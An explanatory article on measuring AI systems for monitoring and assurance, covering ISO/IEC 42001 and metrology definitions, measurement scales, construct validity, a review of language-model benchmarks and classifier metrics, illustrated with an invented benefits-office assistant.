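# Measurement in the monitoring and assurance of AI systems

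## What measurement is and how it differs from monitoring and evaluation

Measurement is the process of determining a value for a property of something, such as the length of a rod or the amount of glucose in a blood sample. For an AI system, the property might be the share of its answers that are wrong or the time it takes to answer. Organisations that build or run AI systems measure them before release and again in use, because a system can write fluently and still be wrong, and reading a handful of its answers will not show how often. Monitoring, evaluation and assurance use the measured values. Monitoring means determining the status of a system, process or activity, usually by measuring it repeatedly. Evaluation means judging a system against a purpose or criterion, using measured values and any other available evidence. Assurance means using evidence and argument to give other people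 justified confidence that the system meets stated requirements.

In an invented example, a benefits office has an AI assistant that answers 50,000 questions a month from people who claim housing or disability payments. The office mainly wants to know what share of those answers contBain a material error, meaning one that would change what a claimant receives or does. Giving the wrong deadline for an appeal would count, but clumsy wording would not.

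### The definition in the ISO standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for organisations that want a formal system for managing the AI they build or use. Its entire definition of measurement is "process to determine a value" (ISO/IEC, 2023, entry 3.19).

A separate entry defines "process" as a set of connected activities that turns inputs into a result. The benefits office's measurement is therefore the whole procedure, from pulling answers out of the log to dividing one count by another, and the percentage it produces is the value. The distinction matters because two teams can report the same percentage when one has graded answers drawn at random and the other has graded only the answers that claimants complained about.

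The standard has no entry for "value", which apparently need not be a number. ISO/IEC define performance as a "measurable result", and a note allows the findings to be qualitative. One such result is that the assistant passes every question about a bereavement to a human member of staff. The standard also uses "performance" for both how well the AI system does and how well the organisation's arrangements for managing it do, and readers have to work out from the context which one applies.

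The definition has little detail because ISO did not write it for AI. All ISO management system standards share a structure, with identical clause numbers and core definitions, so the same five words must apply to a factory that tracks defects and a security team that tracks intrusions. Some standards add to the definition. *Measurement*, from the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA), reproduces the entry from ISO 9000:2015, the vocabulary for quality management, which includes a note that the value is generally that of a quantity. The word "generally" allows for other kinds of values. ISO/IEC 42001 has no such note.

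Entry 3.20 defines monitoring as "determining the status of a system, a process or an activity". According to its note, this can involve checking, supervising or critically observing, none of which requires a number. Someone at the benefits office who checks each morning that the assistant is running and still has this year's payment rates is monitoring it. If the office also calculates the assistant's error rate every month, it is monitoring by measurement. A single test before launch also produces a value, but it doesn't show the assistant's status six months later.

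The standard does not define evaluation, but its requirements on risk show how it uses the word. Evaluating AI risks means comparing the results of the risk analysis with the organisation's risk criteria and prioritising the risks for treatment. A measurement can supply a result to compare, but somebody has to choose the criterion. The office could know its error share to a tenth of a percentage point and still not know whether that share is low enough for a service that people rely on to pay their rent.

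### The stricter definition in metrology

Metrology, the science of measurement, uses a more demanding definition of measurement. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which brings together eight international organisations including ISO and IEC, maintains the International Vocabulary of Metrology (VIM), whose current edition is the third (VIM3). *VIM3 2.1 measurement* defines measurement as the "process of experimentally obtaining one or more quantity values" that one can reasonably attribute to a quantity.

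So the value has to belong to a quantity, roughly a property that comes in amounts or at least in degrees, and has to come from experiment. JCGM read "experimentally" broadly enough to include models and calculations based on theory. According to the notes to the entry, measurement first requires a description of the quantity that suits the intended use of the result, a procedure, and a calibrated measuring system that follows the procedure under stated conditions. According to a 2013 annotation, the person measuring first chooses how much uncertainty the result may carry, then picks a procedure and a system that will stay within that limit.

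Tests of AI systems meet some of these conditions more easily than others. Writing down a procedure is fairly easy. Calibration, which means comparing an instrument's readings with known reference values, is harder because no laboratory keeps a reference AI system with a certified error rate. The nearest equivalent is probably to give graders answers whose faults experts have already agreed on and count how many of those faults they find. An office that skips this step has still measured something in ISO's sense, though a metrologist could fairly say that it has not measured anything.

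VIM3 also excludes nominal properties from measurement. These sort things into kinds that have no order, as blood groups do. Much of what AI systems do is sorting of this kind. If the assistant files a question under "housing" rather than "disability", the label is not a quantity, and checking it is not measurement. However, another note to the same entry includes the counting of entities in measurement. The office's verdict on whether one answer is materially wrong is nominal, so it is not strictly a measurement, but the office can measure its assistant by counting the wrong answers in a month and calculating their share.

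### What the fourth edition would change

ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), the voting draft of the fourth edition, keeps the existing definition of measurement, which excludes nominal properties, but adds a chapter of twenty entries about them. It calls finding the value of a nominal property "examination" and gives it a parallel set of terms, including calibration, traceability and uncertainty. Under this vocabulary, deciding whether one answer is materially wrong would be an examination with its own uncertainty. Having a term for this seems useful, because any doubt about individual verdicts also makes the count of wrong answers uncertain.

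Ordinal properties, such as severity ratings, have an order but no unit. A 4 is worse than a 2, but it makes no sense to call it twice as bad. The drafters reconsidered whether such properties are quantities, and ISO/IEC chose to change as little as possible. Ordinal properties remain quantities and can be measured, even though they cannot be subtracted or divided. Other boundaries moved back and forth during drafting. *An overview of the VIM4 2CD* (Mari, 2023), a set of slides on the 2023 draft, showed a wider definition of metrology that included examination, while the definition of measurement stayed the same. The 2026 draft keeps the existing definitions of both.

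JCGM had not published the new edition by early December 2026. The 2021 draft drew about 2,000 comments and the 2023 draft about 750, and the committee's two working groups could not agree on whether to redefine measurement uncertainty as the doubt that remains after measuring. According to the minutes in JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), the draft kept the old definition, and in January the members agreed to a six-month vote that allowed only editorial corrections. ISO and IEC set their own ballot for 21 April to 14 July. ISO still lists the new edition as under development and ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology* (2007), or VIM3, as current. The VIM working group is due to meet again from 7 to 11 December, according to *JCGM-WG2:VIM* (2026), a notice from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM).

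Metrologists are considering AI as they do this. JCGM also reports a November 2025 workshop on AI and measurement uncertainty. Participants saw a need for terminology that both the metrology and AI communities recognise, and the uncertainty of AI classification came up as a subject for the committee.

### Four kinds of scale

Nominal and ordinal are two of the four scale types in common use. The type decides what arithmetic makes sense with a value.

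| Scale | What one can say about two values | Example from an AI system | Arithmetic that makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Topic of a question: housing, disability | Counting each category, finding the most common one |
| Ordinal | Which is higher | Severity of an error, rated 1 to 5 | The same, plus medians and percentiles |
| Interval | How far apart they are | A model's rating on a chess-style leaderboard | The same, plus differences and means |
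| Ratio | How many times larger one is | Response time, number of errors, share of answers with an error | The same, plus ratios and percentage changes |

The last column follows from testing whether a conclusion stays true when the values are relabelled. A nominal scale allows any new labels, as long as different things keep different labels. An ordinal scale allows any new numbers that keep the order. An interval scale allows only changes of the form *y = ax + b*, with *a* positive, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, and a ratio scale only *y = ax*, as in converting seconds to milliseconds. If a statement is true under one permitted labelling and false under another, it reflects the choice of numbers rather than the system.

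Leaderboard ratings are the least obvious entry in the table. On some leaderboards, people pick the better of two models' answers, and the Elo rating formula, borrowed from chess, turns their picks into scores. On the usual version of the scale, a 100-point gap means that the higher-rated model should win about 64% of the time, whether the ratings are 1,100 and 1,000 or 1,500 and 1,400. Adding 500 points to every model's rating would not change any prediction. It therefore makes sense to say that a model at 1,400 leads one at 700 by 700 points, but not that it is twice as good.

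### Why averaging severity ratings is doubtful

Suppose the benefits office has its graders rate each material error from 1 (a nuisance) to 5 (the claimant loses a payment for good), and compares ten errors from each of two versions of the assistant. In this invented example, all ten errors from version A get a 3, while version B gets seven 2s and three 5s. Version A averages 3.0 and version B averages 2.9, so B looks slightly better.

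But the ratings only give an order, and the office could equally have labelled the five levels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. Version A would still average 3.0, but B would average 4.4 and look much worse, even though none of the errors has changed. Averaging the original ratings assumes that the step from 2 to 3 adds as much harm to a claimant as the step from 4 to 5, which nobody at the office has checked.

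People often average such ratings, and sometimes this does no harm. If one version has at least as large a share of errors as the other at or above every level, and a larger share at or above some level, its average will be worse under any labels that keep the order. But when the two distributions cross, as they do here, the choice of labels can change which version has the worse average. Only 30% of B's errors are rated 3 or above, compared with all of A's, but 30% of B's errors are rated 5 and none of A's are.

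Relabelling the levels doesn't change which median is lower, but the median favours B (2 against 3) and doesn't show that three claimants lost their money. Reporting the share of errors at each level, or the share rated 4 or above, is safer because these shares are based on counts, and ordinary arithmetic applies to them. The office could also replace the ratings with a quantity that has a unit, such as the money each claimant loses, and average that, but this would leave out any harm that isn't financial.

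### The parts of a measurement

Whatever the scale, someone who reports a measurement should be able to name its parts. One part is the object, the thing that has the property being measured. For the benefits office, the object is the assistant as claimants use it, meaning the underlying model together with its instructions and the documents it draws on. If any of these changes, the assistant counts as a different object for measurement.

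The measurand is the exactly specified quantity that the office wants to determine, here the share of the assistant's answers in a given month that contain a material error. Specifying it takes care, especially when the office is really interested in a construct, an abstract property such as safety that can be measured only through something observable, and the value may not be a valid measure of that construct.

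The procedure is the set of written steps that specify how to draw answers from the log, which benefit rules to check them against, and what to do when two graders disagree. It includes the metric, which is the formula that turns observations into a value. The office's metric is the number of materially wrong answers divided by the number of answers graded.

The instrument is whatever produces the observations, such as a thermometer in a laboratory. Here it is the sample of answers, the grading guide and the grader. The grader may be a benefits specialist or another AI model. If the office swaps one grader for another, it has changed its instrument, and a jump in the error share the following month may have nothing to do with the assistant.

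The measurement produces a value, in this case a percentage. At 50,000 answers a month, each percentage point represents 500 answers, so small differences between values matter if they are real. Judging whether they are real requires knowing the measurement uncertainty, which is the spread of values that could reasonably be attributed to the measurand. If the office grades only a sample, and its graders make mistakes, it should report a range around the percentage, which it can calculate with standard methods.

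### What clause 9.1 leaves to the organisation

Clause 9.1 of ISO/IEC 42001, "Monitoring, measurement, analysis and evaluation", requires an organisation to determine what it needs to monitor and measure, which methods to use, when to monitor and measure, and when to analyse and evaluate the results. The organisation must also keep documented evidence, as the consultancy site ISO 42001 Consultant explains. Another consultancy, Tech Jack Solutions, adds that the methods must ensure valid results.

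The benefits office might decide to measure material errors and response times every month, with specialists grading a random sample of answers under the written guide. It might then review the figures in the first week of the next month with someone who has the authority to take the assistant offline. Setting a separate date for the analysis guards against a fairly common failure, in which an organisation collects figures for a year and nobody looks at them.

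Tech Jack Solutions also point out that the organisation must evaluate effectiveness as well as performance. Effectiveness is how far the organisation did what it planned and got the results it planned for. If the office planned to update the assistant's payment rates every April and forgot, it failed on effectiveness, even if the rates did not change that year and the error share stayed low.

The clause leaves the organisation free to decide what to monitor and measure, as IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* notes. In principle, one office could satisfy it by counting material errors and another by counting the staff who had finished a training course. Other parts of the standard narrow the choice somewhat. For instance, the organisation must set risk criteria and design its risk assessments so that repeating them can give consistent, valid and comparable results,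 which is hard to do with training records alone. Still, anyone who relies on a certificate under this standard would do well to ask what the holder measures.

They should also ask what the holder means by monitoring, because the word has a second official sense. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-4, uses monitoring for "any type of measurement" of a system after deployment, and its examples include evaluation and plain information gathering. In the report, deployment begins once the system is at least partly in operation. Monitoring in ISO's sense has no set starting point and need not produce a value. The office's monthly error share is monitoring in both senses. A graded test in the week before launch is measurement in ISO's sense but is not monitoring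 in NIST's.

This difference could matter in a contract. A supplier that promises "monitoring" might satisfy NIST's wording by running one evaluation a year, or ISO's by providing a dashboard light that shows the service is up. In either case, the supplier might not find out how many claimants got a wrong answer.

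## Defining the quantity to be measured

The head of the benefits office will probably ask whether the assistant is accurate, not what share of its answers contain a material error. Nobody can measure accuracy until it is defined more precisely. A lawyer might take it to mean that every sentence agrees with the regulations. A caseworker might care only whether claimants end up with the right payment, and an engineer whether the assistant retrieved the right page of guidance. All three could test the assistant carefully and report different figures without anyone having made a mistake.

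Accuracy in this loose sense is a construct, so the office has to decide what to observe in its place. Evaluators often skip this step. Many evaluations lack a precise account of what was measured, according to *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post by Keller, Steed and Bergman on the research blog of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Their example is a claim about mathematical reasoning that rests on how often a system gets maths problems right.

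### Four levels between a worry and a number

*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) borrows a four-level framework that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001 for concepts such as democracy. The background concept is everything that people might mean by a term. The systematized concept is one explicit definition, together with an account of what someone could observe if it applied. The measurement instruments are the tools and procedures that produce values, which in *Position* include the scoring rule, the graders and their guidelines. The measurements are the values produced.

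Three steps lead from the top level to the bottom. In systematization, people narrow the background concept to a definition. In operationalization, they build instruments that fit the definition, and in application they use the instruments on actual outputs. In a fourth process, interrogation, they work in the other direction, checking the values and the instruments against the original concept.

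The paper's running example is text that demeans social groups. To systematize it, an evaluator first picks the groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. The evaluator then searches the research literature for patterns of language that mark such text, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. Each pattern gets a variable, which is the number of times the pattern occurs in an output, and the amount of demeaning text is the sum of these variables. The evaluator decides who will do the counting only after defining this quantity. Sociolinguists know the patterns, members of the groups know what it is like to be demeaned, and crowdworkers are cheaper but may need more training.

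Every step before the choice of counters is done in writing, so people who can't read a grading script can still object to the definition. Wallach and colleagues think that machine-learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. Their examples include StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two benchmarks for stereotyping that define a stereotype only broadly, so crowdworkers had to decide for themselves, for instance, whether a true generalisation counts.

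The benefits office would have the same trouble if it told its graders only to "flag inaccurate answers". Graders would each decide for themselves what counts as inaccurate. Their disagreements would look like carelessness, but the cause would be a policy question that the office had not answered.

### Three definitions of an error

The office could count all inaccuracies, only material errors, or only the claimants harmed by an answer. Four invented answers show how these measures differ.

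| Answer | Any inaccuracy | Material error | Claimant harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a form's old name but links to the right form | Yes | No | No |
| Gives an appeal deadline that is a month too late; the claimant finds the right date in a letter and appeals in time | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gives the same wrong deadline; the claimant appeals too late and loses the payment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Makes only true statements but leaves out a supplement that the claimant could have had; the claimant never applies | No | Yes | Yes |

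The answer about the supplement shows that these differ in kind, not just in strictness. A grader who looks for false statements would pass the answer, though it costs the claimant money every month.

Counting every inaccuracy is the easiest option to explain, and graders don't have to judge which ones matter. But an outdated form name would count as much as a wrong deadline, so the team that maintains the assistant could halve the figure by correcting form names without making any claimant better off.

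Harm is closest to what the office cares about, but it doesn't appear in the log. It may take months to happen, and some claimants never find out that they missed a payment. Harm also depends on the claimant, since only one of the two people who got the same wrong deadline lost anything. An assistant with wary users would therefore score better than an identical one with trusting users.

The office therefore chooses to measure material errors. A specialist can judge whether an answer contains one within days, using the conversation and the benefit rules, and the judgment depends on the answer rather than on the claimant's luck. But an error that loses a claimant £2 counts the same as one that loses a claimant their home, so the office also wants the share of errors at each level of severity. The connection between material errors and harm remains an assumption until someone checks it.

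NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan for a future standard on testing AI, describes this trade-off in general terms. Simplifying a concept may help evaluators get consistent results, but they learn less about the system, and validity can suffer. The plan also warns about narrowing the object by accident. If an organisation wants to know whether its system is secure but tests only the model inside it, it leaves out the infrastructure. The benefits office would make a similar mistake if it tested the model without the documents the assistant draws on, because last year's payment rates would be in those documents.

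### Writing the measurand down

People could still disagree about what "the share of answers with a material error" means. A fuller definition might be the share of the assistant's answers to claimants in a calendar month that contain at least one false statement or omission that would change what the claimant receives or does, if the claimant acted on the answer. Graders judge each answer by the rules in force on the day the assistant gave it and the facts the claimant had provided.

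Most of the extra words prevent a dispute. "If the claimant acted on the answer" means that graders do not have to guess which claimants would have checked it. "The facts that the claimant had given" means that the assistant is not blamed for not knowing about a lodger whom nobody mentioned, though the office may want to count a failure to ask about lodgers as an omission. The office would also have to specify whether an "answer" is a single reply or a whole conversation, since the assistant might give a wrong date and correct it two messages later.

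The denominator needs as much care. Suppose claimants ask 55,000 questions in a month, and the assistant answers 50,000 of them and passes the other 5,000 to staff. If 1,100 answers contain a material error, that is 2.2% of the answers but 2.0% of the questions. If the office divides by questions, the assistant can improve its error rate by passing hard questions to staff. It can do the same if the office divides by answers, because the questions it passes on are probably the ones it would have got wrong. The office should therefore also report the share of questions that the assistant passes to staff.

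Wallach and colleagues point out that the population, the full set of things a value is supposed to describe, is traditionally outside the four levels. Social scientists often start with a dataset someone else has fixed, but anyone measuring a generative AI system usually has to choose which outputs to look at.

### Two routes from engineering

Software engineers had a procedure for turning a question into a number long before chatbots. ISO and IEC publish it with the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) as standard 15939. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2017) starts with an information need, which is something a manager has to know to make a decision. The manager's staff then find entities with attributes relevant to that need. Standards Australia's *AS/NZS ISO/IEC 15939:2013* (2013), an earlier edition, pairs each later stage with the operation that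 produces it. A measurement method applied to an attribute gives a base measure, a measurement function combines base measures into a derived measure, and a model turns measures into an indicator, which somebody can act on.

At the benefits office, the information need might be whether to let the assistant keep answering questions about disability payments next month. The entities are its answers, and the attribute is whether each one contains a material error. The base measures are the number of answers graded and the number found to contain a material error, and the derived measure is the second divided by the first. The indicator is that share compared with a limit, with a rule for what happens if the share exceeds it.

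Readers who move between the two traditions can easily misread the word "indicator" because its meaning differs between them. For Wallach and colleagues, an indicator is a variable close to the raw observations, such as the number of times a phrase occurs. In the ISO model, it is the final result that the manager receives.

NIST has proposed a method designed for AI in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft published in August 2026 and open for comments until 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation that follows the method builds an assessment from "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to the concepts it wants to measure. The consultant Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names the four stages: articulate and organize, define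 and construct, apply and measure, and synthesize and interrogate.

The benefits office might begin by writing down its objective, that claimants should get the money they are entitled to without waiting on the phone. It could then define material error and set up two evaluations, one using a fixed set of past questions and the other a sample of live answers. After running both, it would consider what the results mean for that objective. NIST does not supply a list of tests that every system must pass. Marks approves of this, having seen many risk assessments that provided no evidence beyond the fact that they had been completed.

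These routes overlap a good deal, but each makes a different decision explicit. Wallach and colleagues' four levels draw attention to the choice of definition, which is easy to overlook in the ISO model. *Systems and software engineering — Measurement process* includes a "measurable concept", but its worked examples are productivity, quality and project progress, and managers rarely dispute what those mean the way people dispute fairness. The ISO model is better on arithmetic and on the decision that the number will serve, whereas someone could follow all four levels impeccably and produce a figure that no one needed. TEVV-Athlon starts with the organisation's objective and returns to it at the end, and it allows for several kinds of test, but it leaves the definition and the formula to the user. The office could sensibly use the ISO model to identify the decision, Wallach and colleagues'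 levels to debate the definition, and NIST's stages to plan more than one test.

### Evidence that the value means what it should

Even if the office words its definition carefully, its graders may measure something else in practice. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) distinguishes a criterion, which people can measure directly, such as accuracy on textbook linear algebra questions, from a construct, which they cannot, such as mathematical reasoning. The further a claim goes beyond what was measured, the more evidence the office needs to justify it. "Claimants can rely on the assistant" therefore needs more evidence than "2% of March's answers contained a material error", which stays close to the observations.

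Researchers sort the evidence for validity into kinds, and the office could collect all of the main ones.

| Kind of validity | What the office wants to find out | A test of the error share |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Whether the measure looks reasonable | Show advisers and claimants the definition and 20 graded answers, and ask which verdicts surprise them |
| Content | Whether it covers the whole concept and nothing else | List every way in which an answer could cost a claimant money or a right, and look for each one in the grading guide |
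| Convergent | Whether it agrees with another sound measure of the same thing | Have caseworkers judge the same answers independently, and compare the two error shares topic by topic |
| Discriminant | Whether it stays apart from measures of other things | Rewrite correct answers in clumsy prose and see whether graders start failing them |
| Predictive | Whether it forecasts related events outside the measure | Grade conversations from six months ago and check whether late appeals and payment corrections were commoner after wrong answers |
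| Consequential | What happens because people use it | Compare how often the assistant passes questions to staff before and after the error share becomes a target |

The predictive test uses old conversations because the office ought to warn the claimant once graders find a wrong answer in this month's log, and the warning would prevent the harm that the test is meant to detect. This test is also the only one here that checks the office's assumption about material errors and harm.

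Discriminant failures are easy to miss because the numbers still look sensible. Wallach and colleagues mention evidence that scores on mathematical reasoning can vary with how often particular numbers occur in a system's training data, which should be irrelevant to reasoning. The test is harder to interpret when the concepts are related. Demeaning text is often hostile too, so measures of the two should correlate somewhat, and a very high or very low correlation would be a bad sign. Wallach and colleagues also list a seventh kind of validity, hypothesis validity, which means checking that the measurements agree with something already known. If the office knows that errors rise every April, when payment rates change, but its measured error rate stays flat that month, it should be suspicious of its graders.

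A failed test doesn't show where the fault lies. If wrong answers don't predict more late appeals, the definition may be poor, or it may be fine and the graders bad at applying it. Wallach and colleagues suggest repeating the test with a different instrument built on the same definition. If the caseworkers' verdicts predict late appeals, the graders are more likely to be at fault. If neither set of verdicts does, the office should look at the definition again. AI graders need this kind of check as much as human graders do.

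Consequential validity differs from the other kinds because a measure can track its construct perfectly and still cause harm once people act on it. According to Marks, NIST's draft discusses Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure when it becomes a target. At the benefits office, the most likely harm is that the assistant would decline anything complicated, which would most hurt claimants in the most complex circumstances.

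No number of passed tests proves validity outright. Economists Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *The Measurement Revolution?*, trace this view to a 1955 paper by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. On their account, theory implies a network of relationships that a construct should have with other things, and each relationship that holds up rules out some rival interpretations of a score. Wallach and colleagues say that high stakes call for more evidence, but that there is no definitive answer to how much is enough. They add that validity does not carry over to a new setting. If the office lets the assistant answer questions about pensions, it has to run the tests again.

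### What reviewers found in 445 benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how well the builders of language-model benchmarks do all this. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, three covered from 2018 to 2024 and three from 2020 to 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model, GPT-4o mini, cut those to 522. Then 29 experts read the remaining articles and kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. For each one, they recorded what the builders said they were measuring, the task, the scoring and the claims.

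Authors defined what they were measuring in 78.2% of the articles, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, meaning that the term had many possible definitions or no clear one. So about 41% of all the articles had a definition that most people would accept, 37% had a contested one and 22% had none.

The tasks often differed from real use. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 28.5% used only tasks invented for the benchmark. In 12.3% of the benchmarks, all the items came from datasets chosen because they were easy to get, and in another 27.0% some did. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, and the reviewers counted fairly modest evidence, such as a suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better.

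Two reviewers coded a random 46 of the review's papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Some of the percentages might therefore change noticeably with a different team. Still, the coding is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one in statistical testing. The review also excludes benchmarks that AI companies released without peer review, and anything after 2024.

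Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

1. Define the phenomenon, say what the definition leaves out, and measure its parts separately.
2. Measure only that phenomenon. If a test demands a fiddly output format, find out how many failures are due to the format.
3. Choose items that represent the whole task. Exams taken without a calculator have convenient numbers in them, so a good score may not carry over to awkward ones.
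4. Admit the limits of any dataset taken over from earlier work.
5. Prepare for contamination, which happens when test items leak into a model's training data, by keeping some items back.
6. Use statistics to compare models.
7. Analyse the errors, to see whether they are failures of the ability in question or of something else.
8. Justify the claim that the benchmark measures what it is supposed to measure.

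The paper applies the list to GSM8K, a well-known set of maths word problems for schoolchildren. It finds that GSM8K is a generally valid measure of performance on school maths, though contamination has probably raised scores over the years. It is more cautious about treating a GSM8K score as a measure of "logical reasoning".

This advice has since reached official guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. The network's *Best Practice* tells outside evaluators to settle their objective, define the construct and then check construct validity, and several of its instructions match the review's checklist almost word for word. It also warns that the decision to automate grading can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score. The benefits office could automate a check on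 payment rates in an afternoon. Checking for a supplement that the assistant should have mentioned is harder, and an office in a hurry might quietly drop omissions from its definition.

### Whether there is anything stable to measure

The office can count March's errors without deciding whether accuracy is a real property of its assistant. The list of answers is finite, and each answer either contains a material error or does not, even if graders sometimes misjudge one. The difficulty starts when someone uses March's figure to predict June's, or says that one assistant is simply more accurate than another. Both the prediction and the comparison seem to assume a latent attribute, a lasting property of the system that shows up in its answers but that nobody can observe directly.

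Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, adopts that assumption as a working hypothesis. On this view, stable latent attributes exist, and if a general model of them keeps giving consistent results and good predictions, that is evidence that they are real. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) introduces the simplest such model, the latent factor model. Its usual form is *x = λθ + e*, where *x* is a system's score on a benchmark, *θ* is the hidden ability, *λ* is how strongly the benchmark depends on that ability, and *e* is everything specific to that benchmark. If *x* and *θ* are on standardised scales and the *e* terms are unrelated to *θ* and to one another, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their *λ*s, so values of 0.9 and 0.8 give a correlation of 0.72. Several maths benchmarks that measure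 one ability should therefore correlate with one another. If they correlate just as strongly with tests of something else, there is little reason to call that ability mathematical.

However, these correlations may arise because training a bigger model on more data can raise its scores on many benchmarks at once, whether or not the benchmarks share a single underlying ability. Perrier also argues that systems may not fit into a single ranking, which is a deeper problem and, I think, the best reply to the hypothesis.

 

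Suppose one assistant makes material errors in 1% of its answers about housing and 6% of those about disability, while a rival makes them in 3% of both. If the questions are split evenly between the two topics, the rival has the lower overall error rate, 3.0% against 3.5%. If 80% are about housing, the first assistant has the lower rate, 2.0% against 3.0%. Which one is "more accurate" therefore depends on the mix of questions users ask. Perrier deals with this by allowing several attributes, or orderings that leave some pairs of systems unranked. That is reasonable, but each extra attribute makes the hypothesis easier to defend against contrary evidence, and so harder to test.

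Operationalists avoid the problem by holding that a capability is nothing more than performance on a given test. But then two tests could never give conflicting results about the same capability, and a leaked test could never misrepresent it. People who worry about contamination evidently believe that a score can be an inaccurate measure of something beyond test performance.

Dell and Rambachan take a more relaxed, pragmatic view. They discuss economists who use AI to measure things like policy uncertainty, but their argument also applies to measuring AI. They see measurement as disciplined simplification, since a map as large as the country would be useless. Many measures of one concept are possible, and researchers should choose among them by stating their aims and validating against explicit criteria. One worry is that a measure that served the office well in March may fail after a change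 in the law. Any reason to expect it to keep working will probably depend on something stable in the assistant or its surroundings. Dell and Rambachan can answer that the office should validate again after the change. This works for a monthly error share but is less helpful to someone who must decide before the new data arrive.

In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) raise a different objection, that benchmarks reflect value choices that their scores conceal. They cite an analysis of 20 question-answering datasets, several of which had too many questions about men and Western places. A model could do well on such a test and still serve much of the world badly. They also argue that popular benchmarks become standards by habit, and that the resulting prestige goes mostly to well-funded laboratories.

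The benefits office has made choices of this kind too. It gives every answer equal weight, so a group that asks 5% of the questions accounts for only 5% of the total. If the error share for that group rose from 2% to 12%, the overall figure would rise by only half a percentage point. Equal weighting is therefore a decision about whose mistakes matter, even though the formula doesn't make that obvious.

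A defender of measurement can concede all of this and still hold that the resulting value is not a matter of opinion. People choose the quantity, but once they have chosen it, the number of wrong answers does not depend on what they think. Making the definition explicit also lets critics challenge it. Branford and Kraft's argument still has some force, because publishing a definition does not give claimants any power to change it. The office could partly address this by inviting some claimants to the meeting where it decides what counts as an error.

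## Choosing a method for measuring performance

Once the office has defined what counts as an error, it needs a method for finding errors that suits what the system produces. Statisticians settled the main metrics long ago for systems that sort cases into categories, but the methods for systems that write free text or carry out tasks in many steps are newer and still debated.

### Systems that classify

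Suppose the benefits office also uses a program to flag new claims from people in hardship, such as a family with no money for food, so that staff can deal with them the same day. 1,000 claims arrive, and caseworkers later establish that 50 of the claimants were in hardship.

| | In hardship | Not in hardship | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
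| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

For a classifier, accuracy means specifically the share of all cases that it sorts correctly, which here is (40 + 855) / 1,000, or 89.5%. Recall is the share of people in hardship whom the program flagged, 40 out of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged people who were in hardship, 40 out of 135, or about 30%. The false positive rate is the share of people not in hardship whom the program flagged, 95 out of 950, or 10%.

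Accuracy is a poor measure of performance whenever the category that matters is rare. A program that flagged nobody would be right about 950 of the 1,000 claims. Its accuracy would be 95%, higher than the real program's, but it would not help any family.

Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse because both concern false alarms. A supplier could truthfully advertise a false positive rate of 10% even if seven flags in ten were wrong. Precision also depends on how common hardship is. If 200 of the 1,000 claimants were in hardship, the same recall and false positive rate would produce 160 correct flags and 80 wrong ones, and precision would be 67%. The office therefore can't rely on a precision figure from another city or a milder winter.

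Which metric should come first depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives the example of a hiring tool, where an employer might want high recall to avoid missing strong candidates, or high precision to filter out unqualified ones. For hardship, it seems fairly clear that recall should come first. If a false alarm takes a caseworker ten minutes, 95 of them take about 16 hours, whereas each missed case may be a family that goes hungry.

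Most such programs compute a probability for each claim and flag those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually also produces more false alarms. If staff also see the probabilities, these should be well calibrated, meaning that they match how often hardship actually occurs. For example, about 30% of the claims given a 30% chance of hardship should turn out to be hardship cases. The usual check is to sort the claims into bins by predicted probability, find the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the actual share of hardship cases, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of claims in its bin.

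Because 5% of the claims here are in hardship, a program that gave every claim a 5% chance would be perfectly calibrated. It would still be useless because it would fail on discrimination, which is how often a claim in hardship gets a higher probability than a claim that is not. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for hardship and 0 for no hardship, so lower is better. This program would score 0.0475, which looks excellent, so the office should compare any Brier score with that of a constant guess.

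### Three ways to test language models and agents

Someone has to grade the assistant's answers before they can go in a table like this one. The same is true of the work of AI agents, which are systems that use tools such as a web browser to carry out a task in a series of steps. Evaluators have three main options for grading.

An automated benchmark is the cheapest method to repeat. The office could collect a few hundred past questions with known answers, such as payment rates and appeal deadlines, and have a program score every new version of the assistant on them. Every version gets the same test, so a fall in the score is easy to notice. Most of the cost is in writing the questions and checking the answers. The typical failure is that the test covers only what a machine can score. Old questions may also leak into training data.

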